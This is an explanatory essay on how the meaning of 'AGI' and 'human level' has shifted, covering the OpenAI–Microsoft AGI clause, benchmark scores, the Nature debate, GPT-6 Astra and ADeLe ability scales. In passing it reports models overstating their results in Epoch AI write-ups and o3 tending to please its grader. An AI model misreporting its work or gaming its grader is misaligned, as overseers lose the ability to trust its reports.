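There was a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue, even though the change looks like cheating. People had treated chess as a sign of intelligence because every strong player they had met could also hold a conversation, find the way home and learn to cook. Deep Blue could do none of these things, which showed that a machine can play chess well without them. Similarly, a doctor who discovers that a symptom has a second, harmless cause is right to stop relying on it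 to diagnose a disease. Changing the test becomes suspicious only when critics reject one test after another and never say what would satisfy them.

Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model, could do about 600 tasks, including playing many games, labeling images, chatting and operating a robot, so the obvious complaint about chess programs, that they do only one thing, didn't apply to it. DeepMind's Nando de Freitas claimed that only scale now separated such systems from AGI. Loukides asked how many tasks would be enough, thousands or millions, and whether anyone could list them. He also suggested that intelligence requires some sort of agency. A child can refuse to do homework and a dog can refuse to sit, but Gato couldn't decide that it would rather play chess than Go.

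That made the standard harder to meet and replaced a test of generality with a test of autonomy. If intelligence requires the ability to refuse, a tool that does what its user asks can never count as intelligent, however many tasks it can do well.

### A name for generality

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, dates the term "artificial general intelligence" to 1997. The term was a counterpoint to expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules in one narrow field. It spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who, in Mitchell's account, thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal of broadly capable machines. Ben Goertzel, one of these researchers, told Musser that anybody who talked at the time about building real thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase".

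Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI then, considered the new term "a pejorative". It divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, although many of the narrow projects later helped to advance machine intelligence. Under the definition, expert systems and Deep Blue were clearly narrow, and no existing program was general.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most exact version in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and expressed this as a formula:

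intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. A chess program gets a low score because it collects reward in only a small fraction of these environments.

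Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula ranks systems but includes no threshold for AGI and no reference to humans. An "agent" here is anything that responds to what it observes. A written answer counts as a response, so even a system that only talks would get some score.

### The charter and the contract

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers such as Goertzel had used the term mainly to mean breadth of ability. The charter added autonomy, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions, and required AGI to outperform people rather than match them. It doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours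 or most wages, and much paid work, such as plumbing, still has to be done by hand.

The definition of AGI became commercially important in 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to consider AGI achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

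The threshold was therefore profit, not revenue, and the systems only had to be *able* to earn it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as a condition on top of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected its first annual profit in 2029. A machine that could do every job as well as a person would not have counted if it cost as much to run as it earned.

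This condition made AGI harder to declare, which protected Microsoft. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* describes how the term divided the two companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used the title phrase to describe companies declaring their own AGI milestones. His preferred benchmark, which AI Now quotes, was "the world growing at 10 percent".

The clause then shrank in two steps. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, but some other rights and revenue sharing still depended on the panel's decision. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total.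 Willison concluded that the clause was dead. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. It had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### Ladders and percentages

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had meanwhile replaced the single line with a series of levels. They placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level, "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A company could therefore truthfully describe its chatbot in a press release either as an "emerging AGI" or as having the lowest available grade. The scheme doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must manage before it stops being narrow. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

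*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, tried to fill that gap with a percentage score. The score has ten components, each worth ten points, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult in all of them. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. Current models did worst at storing new long-term memories, where they scored close to zero.

These figures are much more informative than declaring that AGI has or hasn't arrived, because they show what is missing. The total can still mislead, because a system that was perfect in nine components but could never remember anything new would score 90%, while a person in that condition would struggle to hold down most jobs.

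### The argument in *Nature*

In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because, unlike its predecessors, engineers could program it for almost any calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that later AI would likewise be far better, but not more general in kind.

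Agüera y Arcas has since explained to Musser why a model trained only to predict words should count. He considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. Language isn't cleanly separated from other abilities in language models as it is in people, who can lose language to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is unimpressed because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from much less reading than a person does, rather than from vast amounts of internet text.

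Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) brought the argument to *Nature* in February with *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say there is no "bright line" test for this, but people can still recognise clear cases, such as a human being, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. They sort the evidence into three tiers.

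| Tier | What it takes | Did language models meet it in February 2026, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few people do either |

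They consider the third tier unnecessary because nearly all humans would fail it too. They think critics who demand it are confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form goals of their own or start work unprompted, and that even coding agents usually wait for a user. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy", so by their definition a pure tool can be an AGI. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

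Philosophers on Daily Nous found Chen and colleagues' argument too quick. Will Conner thought it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations, and wanted more argument than a comparison with an oracle. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition, starting from what humans can do but dismissing critics' points about bodies and movement as a bias towards humans.

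Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Chen and colleagues say that people judge one another by behaviour too. Maudlin answers that people who do this also know that the other person has a human brain and isn't cheating with a phone. He has a strong point about the meaning of "intelligence", but it matters less for policy, because a system that can break into a bank is just as dangerous even if it works unintelligently.

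### What the critics said and what happened next

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which benchmarks don't measure. Developers can train on material that closely resembles the test. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

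Similar behaviour can also have different causes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't mean they reason as people do. In one experiment, language models often agreed with human evaluators about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was mixed, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm verdicts even if told the matter was uncertain.

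In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter as the original standard and criticize Chen and colleagues for ignoring what happens inside the system. But Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves this out, since it counts only the rewards that an agent collects. It doesn't require an agent to have goals of its own either. The older definitions were stricter about breadth, but they don't include all of the requirements that the reply attributes to them.

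Several of the reply's claims about what AI could do were out of date later in 2026. The reply said that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. It also played down their mathematical proofs as rapid searches through existing techniques, applied to isolated problems that in some cases had stayed open mainly because they were obscure. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a model that had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test built from research-level problems. The same model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without step-by-step human guidance. These results make the third tier look much closer than it did in February.

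The claim that models fail on new problems has also weakened. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Its designers built it to defeat memorisation, which was the critics' main complaint about benchmarks, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that it is one more benchmark.

Other claims in the reply have held up better. It said that models rely on people to set tasks and correct mistakes, and at Google DeepMind people were still steering most code changes in September. It also said that models lack persistent goals. The experiments on o3 found one possible goal, a tendency to please the grader, but nothing like a plan of the model's own. We can't infer much from a high mathematics score about whether a model is overconfident when the evidence is mixed. The reply also cites an estimate that AI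 will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and most of that period is still ahead.

### Astra and "Super Intelligence"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman ended the press briefing with those words. Earlier, when asked whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, he had said more cautiously, "I think it might be about this model". In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) reports that Brockman left readers to decide for themselves and added, "I think we're there."

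Reporters differed on whether OpenAI itself was calling Astra AGI. Android Authority wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially doing so and that Brockman was giving a personal view. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and included the charter's definition alongside this claim. Constantin instead gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", a looser phrase that leaves out autonomy and work.

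The launch supported the looser phrase much better than the stricter one. Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and filled out a draft tax return. This is impressive and fairly autonomous, but it doesn't show that the model outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel. By September the contract no longer depended on such a declaration, so nobody had to verify Brockman's announcement of the AGI era.

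Goertzel, who had used Astra, the same product Brockman was judging, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Musser thinks the field once worked to keep people and machines distinct, whereas the leading laboratories now try to erase that distinction.

On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* explains that the order covers federal agencies' official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

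In this vocabulary, a spam filter is super intelligence. Read literally, the call in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* for a prohibition on superintelligence would then seem to cover spam filters. The change in vocabulary on 29 September did not change any system's capabilities, but anyone who writes to a federal agency about superintelligence now has to explain which kind they mean.

### From route finder to coding agent

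The meaning of "tool" has also shifted, mostly towards more autonomy. Karnofsky's example in 2012 was Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to a person. Ten years later, Loukides wrote that most AI systems were still oracles that take a prompt and produce an output, "take it or leave it". He listed GitHub's Copilot as an exception because it placed suggestions directly in a programmer's editor and could learn from the programmer's changes. The programmer still decided whether to keep each suggestion.

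Loukides wanted tools to explain more of their choices, not to become more independent. He imagined a chess program that could tell a player which moves it had rejected and why, and thought doctors might want the same from a diagnostic system. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of a program that reports its alternatives. Developers mostly made tools more independent instead. Fried, for example, describes Astra as working directly inside software "rather than just recommending what a person should do next".

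The definition of tool AI has widened to include some newer products. By 2025, Aguirre's table of AI types listed advanced coding assistants and some controllable agents as tool AI, whereas Karnofsky would have called any program that executes its own choices an agent. Someone who supports tool AI now may therefore accept a system that a supporter in 2012 wanted to avoid.

### Does a moving line mean there is no line?

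The table compares what the main definitions of AGI require on each of the three scales. It includes the last row because official documents now use the word for everything.

| Definition | Generality | Level of ability | Must it act on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game (1950) | Any topic of conversation | Passes for a person | No |
| Minsky's forecast (1970) | Mental, social and physical activities | Does what people ordinarily do | Yes, in effect |
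| Legg and Hutter (2007) | As many environments as possible | No threshold | It must respond, but words may be enough |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Several grades, from unskilled to superhuman | No, graded separately |
| *A Definition of AGI* (2025) | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | No |
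| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Several fields of thought | An individual person | No |
| "Super Intelligence" order (2026) | None required | None required | No |

The definitions differ on several scales at once, so it isn't possible to say how far a single line has moved or in which direction. The charter requires more autonomy and skill than Turing's game does, but most definitions since Minsky's forecast require less physical ability than his did.

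Self-interest explains some of the movement. Companies that sell AI gain attention if AGI arrives early, and AI Now argues that promising AGI is near also helps them raise money. Critics of the industry have the opposite motive. But self-interest doesn't always have the expected effect, as the $100 billion condition shows, and some changes, such as dropping chess as a criterion, were corrections.

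A better way to test whether the distinction is real is to fix one definition and see if people can apply it, and often they can. Deep Blue is narrow by every definition in the table that requires breadth, and a chatbot that cannot act doesn't meet the charter's definition, however capable it becomes. Brockman and Goertzel could agree about every task that Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because the word has several meanings. "Ton" has the same problem, since American, British and metric tons are different weights. This causes trouble for people who sign contracts without saying which they mean, but it doesn't show that differences in weight aren't real.

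Choosing one meaning of AGI would turn a dispute about a word into a question that tests can partly answer, though someone would still have to decide how many tasks count as a wide range. Lawmakers who use the term must choose a meaning. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". They could instead limit autonomy, generality or ability by name, without using the term.

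The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. If she is right, part of the problem with most of these definitions of AGI is that they use human intelligence as the standard.

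## Whether "human level" names anything definite

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people, so they can only be as precise as that comparison. The phrase "human level" doesn't specify which people, what tools they may use or how long they may take.

### Which people, and with what help

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) point out that a company's definition of AGI could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or the average of humanity. Some discussions seem to compare a machine with many people at once.

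Whether a program counts as "human level" depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, asked students to work out the walking speed of a man called Bernard, whose paces are 0.8 metres long. They were given the formula *n*/*P* = 140, in which *n* is the number of steps per minute and *P* is the length of a pace in metres. Bernard takes 140 × 0.8 = 112 steps a minute, so he covers 112 × 0.8 = 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a success rate of 19%. A program that answers correctly does better than four-fifths of those students, but no better than an ordinary engineer.

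Human level also depends on how much time and which tools people have. UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave volunteers two minutes for 13 reasoning questions, or about nine seconds each. Most people would do better with an hour, but a computer would hardly need the extra time. Fletcher and Vu Khan note that Google's search engine has recalled facts better than any person for at least a decade. A language model may recall far more law than an unaided lawyer, but clients don't care whether their lawyer works from memory or looks things up.

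*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a mathematical paper, concludes that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and cannot define anything. Nobody has agreed on which people, tasks and resources the comparison should use, or on how to combine different abilities.

A claim about human level can still be definite if it specifies which people and which test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70%, and Romero and colleagues report that leading models scored 85 to 88%. Shortening this result to "AI has reached human level" makes it vague, because the shorter version omits both the experts and the exam.

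Combining abilities into a single level is harder than choosing which people to compare the machine with. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but the correlation is loose, and an excellent mathematician can be bad at reading maps. A year of chess practice improves little besides chess. A machine's abilities may be linked in other ways, since larger versions of a model often improve at many tasks at once. A machine that matches a person at one task may therefore be far ahead or far behind at another, and anyone who calls the whole system "human-level" has to decide how much each gap counts.

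Fletcher and Vu Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the test for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for "transformative AI" is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This approach supplies a reference group (the other applicants) and a way to weight tasks, but it gives no weight to unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

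### Specialists who cannot see their limits

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are specialists and therefore a poor standard of general intelligence, so agreeing on a reference group would not satisfy them. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

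Goldfeder and colleagues reject two common reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving about and understanding a story. The second is that people can train for almost any profession, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both arguments circular, because both rely on defining generality by what people can do, which guarantees that people have it.

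Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player of all time. Carlsen is very good compared with other people, but a programmer can fairly easily write software that beats him, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess. LeCun said on a podcast, "Chess. We suck," according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He explained that people lack the memory to explore many lines of play. People notice few of these limits because they seldom attempt what no human can do. For example, hardly anyone minds being bad at navigating by echo the way bats do.

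The chess example shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible, so "better than every expert" isn't an upper limit. It is weaker evidence that people aren't general, because generality and ability are separate scales. Someone who plays chess, cooks, keeps accounts and speaks two languages, all rather badly, still has a wide range of skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with a new goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. Researchers would measure progress by how fast it acquires new skills, instead of testing it on an ever-growing list of tasks.

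Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to do best, because getting better at one thing often means getting worse at another. Engineers see this in "negative transfer", when training a network on an additional task harms its performance on the others. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute AlphaFold's success to its designers' focus on proteins, and doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could match it.

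General models have since done better than this argument implies. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can handle both research-level mathematics and office paperwork. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that many large models route each query to specialised parts of the network, so their success comes from internal specialisation. That may well be how they work, but if a general model's success also counts as a success for specialisation, it is hard to see what result would count against the claim. A regulator also still has to deal with one product that does all these things.

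Learning speed is a useful measure, but it has to be defined in as much detail as "human level" does. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself Go in three days and became far stronger than any person. It learned much faster than a human professional if we measure by time, but much more slowly if we measure by games played. Anyone comparing learning speeds has to specify which measure they are using, how good the learner must become, and what it may know at the start.

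The new goal still involves a comparison with people. Its definition requires a system to exceed humans but doesn't specify which ones, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count.

### What a brain could learn in principle

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to LeCun's podcast in December 2025, writing that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation that any other computer can.

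Hassabis granted that Carlsen may not play chess optimally, given his finite memory and limited time for each move. But he found it amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues replied in their paper that this misses the point, even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious. Real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

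They are right that the limits matter. Suppose a program performs a billion steps per second. A person with enough paper could carry out the same steps by hand, but at perhaps one step every ten seconds, they would need more than 300 years to reproduce one second of the program's work. Generality in Turing's sense doesn't account for this difference. Almost any programmable computer with enough memory also has it, so it can't be used to decide when a machine has reached human level. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have learned to do with the limited time and memory they have.

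However, the share of all possible problems that people can handle is also a poor measure. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts must cover about a billion combinations, so a typical rule is an arbitrary list of about a billion answers. A person could learn such a rule only if it had a pattern, such as "yes whenever the first fact is true". People fail at nearly all of these rules, but nobody has a reason to learn the ones they fail at.

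### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which they describe as showing that no single learning method works best for every problem. They conclude that no AI can be good at everything computable.

A lamp is enough to show how the theorem works. Suppose it is off on day 1, on on day 2, and keeps alternating until day 6. What will it do on days 7 and 8? *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a simple proof by counting. If there are *n* cases with *k* possible outcomes each, and someone has observed *m* of them, the number of possibilities that still fit the observations is:

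*k*^(*n* − *m*)

For the lamp, that is 2^(8 − 6) = 4. The table shows how two forecasters score on each possibility. One expects the pattern to continue (off, then on), while the other expects the reverse.

| What the lamp does on days 7 and 8 | Correct guesses if the forecaster expects the pattern to continue | Correct guesses if the forecaster expects the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Off, on | 2 | 0 |
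| On, off | 0 | 2 |
| On, on | 1 | 1 |
| Off, off | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both forecasters average one correct guess out of two, as would someone tossing a coin. No method can do better, because the average gives all four continuations equal weight.

That assumption is the weak point in applying the theorem to real life. Yudkowsky explained why in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Chollet, a software engineer, had used the theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky pointed out that a forecaster who considers every sequence of coin flips equally likely would still give even odds on the next flip after a thousand heads in a row.

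Yudkowsky then compared forecasting rules that would do equally well in a patternless world but not in this one. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias, and poor for most others. A rule devised in the 18th century, known as Laplace's rule of succession, learns the bias from experience:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a 151/227 chance of heads on the next flip, or about 67%. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, but if the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, it settles on a one-third chance of heads. A person soon spots the repetition and predicts each flip almost perfectly. The person's method is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than always predicting 73%. So "more general" has a clear meaning in a world that contains patterns,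 even though no method is best in all conceivable worlds. Yudkowsky added that people can function on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived, because the same laws of physics apply there.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a similar case for neural networks. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and Legg and Hutter used the same measure for environments. Most possible strings of bits have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand, for example, has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. But the data people care about, such as photographs and sentences, are full of regularities, and neural networks tend to favour simple explanations. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise holds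 that intelligence is useful only in worlds with regularities, because in any other world there would be nothing to learn.

The theorem therefore rules out a perfect universal problem-solver but implies very little about a machine that can do what people do. It doesn't apply directly to Legg and Hutter's formula, which Goldfeder and colleagues list as infeasible, because that formula gives more weight to simpler environments and sets no pass mark. Hassabis accepts the theorem's practical lesson that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it has to learn.

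Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks towards nothing. This is true if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose a student has 1,000 hours to prepare for ten exams. If the subjects are unrelated, each gets 100 hours. But if the student spends 600 hours on reading and arithmetic, which help with every exam, and 40 on each subject, every exam benefits from 640 hours of study. A specialist who spends all 1,000 hours on one exam will probably still score higher on it, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, but by much less than their argument implies.

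Majumdar concludes more carefully from the same theorem that a claim of generality has to state what mix of tasks it refers to. Take a system that succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 20% of household repairs. If office work makes up nine-tenths of the mix, the system succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the mix is half and half, the same system succeeds 57.5% of the time. Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system from counting as an AGI, but the proof doesn't show this. If the standard is success at 95% of tasks, the proof depends on moving more than 5% of the mix onto tasks that the system fails.

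### How uneven AI was in late 2026

Three results from the autumn of 2026 show why the mix of tasks matters so much for AI. In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model that contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9% of them. No mathematician could work on thousands of problems in so many fields, so there is no human score to compare with this. Whether people call the model superhuman or say that it usually fails will depend on whether they count the 372 problems or the rest.

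Another leading model often failed to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that when GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and held back the other 41%, even at its highest effort setting. The wrong-answer figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only 4%, so this is a weakness of particular models and not of AI in general.

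In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results don't show how much they would have invented without it.

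These figures come from different models, so they don't describe the strengths and weaknesses of any one system. They do show that we can't safely infer one ability from another in AI, as we usually do with people. An employer can reasonably expect a brilliant mathematician to recognize a failed experiment, but has to test an AI for each of these abilities separately.

### A separate scale for each ability

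Romero and colleagues keep people as the unit of measurement but drop the idea of a single human level. They use 18 scales from an earlier framework called ADeLe. Five cover knowledge of different subjects, and most of the others cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text, modelling other people's minds and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. The scales also cover how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need to do it.

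They build the scales in four steps:

1. They collect questions for which researchers have published human results, from PISA, UK Biobank and three other sources.
2. A language model reads each question and rates how much it demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more, according to written criteria.
3. Language models estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly. They start from the success rate of the people who took the test, then adjust for differences in age, schooling, health and language.
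4. A formula turns this share into a level.

The formula is:

level = −log_*B*(share of people who succeed)

The base *B* is how many times rarer success becomes with each step up the scale. With base 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer a question at level 2. At level 3 the share is 10⁻³, or one person in a thousand, which is about 8 million people in a world of 8 billion. (ADeLe's original rule of thumb was a little different and would put level 3 at about three people in a thousand.)

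A system then gets a level on each scale. The next table compares two invented systems on four of the 18 scales and shows the share of people who can answer questions at each level.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of mathematics and computing | 5 (1 in 100,000) | 3 (1 in 1,000) |
| Logical reasoning | 4 (1 in 10,000) | 3 (1 in 1,000) |
| Modelling other people's minds | 2 (1 in 100) | 3 (1 in 1,000) |
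| Knowing what it doesn't know | 1 (1 in 10) | 3 (1 in 1,000) |
| Average level | 3 | 3 |

Both systems average level 3, and an advertiser could describe either as better than 999 people in 1,000. That would be badly misleading for system A, which might be excellent at finding a proof that a computer will check but terrible at advising patients, who need to hear when the adviser isn't sure. A lawmaker could also use such a profile to limit one dangerous ability, such as knowledge of biology, however bad the system is at everything else.

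Even for system B, which scores three on every scale, the share of people who could match it depends on how closely the four abilities are related. If the same people came top on every scale, the share would be one in a thousand. If the abilities were completely unrelated, it would be (1/1,000)⁴, or one in a trillion, and probably nobody alive could match the system. People's abilities are loosely related, so the actual share is somewhere in between. A system can therefore surpass every individual overall even if it doesn't surpass the best people at any single ability.

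Base 10 was only a starting assumption. When Romero and colleagues compared the ratings with the estimated success rates, they found that the base varied widely between scales. It was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for the length of a task, so about one person in 130 could answer a question rated 3 for knowledge, while about one in 33,000 could do a task rated 3 for length. For comprehension the base was close to 1, which means that questions with higher ratings were hardly any more difficult for people. Higher-rated questions on social reasoning even appeared to be easier, probably because there were too few of them for a good estimate. Some of the scales evidently need new questions before anyone can rely on them.

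The estimates for the world population are the other weak point. Romero and colleagues tested the approach by giving language models the success rate of one group, such as younger people, and asking for the rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while using the group's own rate would have been off by about 7. On TIMSS, a school test of mathematics and science, the models were off by 12 to 16 points, and their estimates tracked the true rates less closely than the groups' own rates did.

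Nobody can run the same check for the whole world, because no one has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. The highest levels are especially doubtful because one of the five sources tested only 189 people, too few to show what one person in a thousand can do.

Using language models to calibrate a scale for language models also looks circular. Romero and colleagues answer that people could take the average human foot as a unit of length and then use it to measure feet. This is a good defence of using humanity as the unit, but it doesn't show that a language model can estimate the unit correctly. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models' Western bias may affect the scales.

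The scales also share a limitation of the exams they are based on, which consist of written questions with agreed answers. Fletcher and Vu Khan argue that human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict, information is missing and it is unclear which rules apply. A manager deciding whether to close a struggling branch faces all three difficulties, and without an answer key, we can't work out what share of people would decide correctly.

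## What human level tells us about superintelligence

Even a precise test for "human level" would not show how far a machine that passed it was from superintelligence. If human minds cover only a small part of a long scale of intelligence, a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range may soon pass the top, and human level is an arbitrary point along the way. If the human range is wide, or something important changes within it, governments and companies have good reason to watch for machines that reach it.

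### A narrow band on a long scale

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because people only deal with minds in that range. On Yudkowsky's scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He thinks the difference in design between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee, because the two humans have the same brain parts.

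He also thinks intelligence could far exceed Einstein's, because evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and disputes over meat rather than physics. If an important insight takes five minutes, a physicist working 16-hour days could have 5,760 of them in a month, but no physicist comes close to that.

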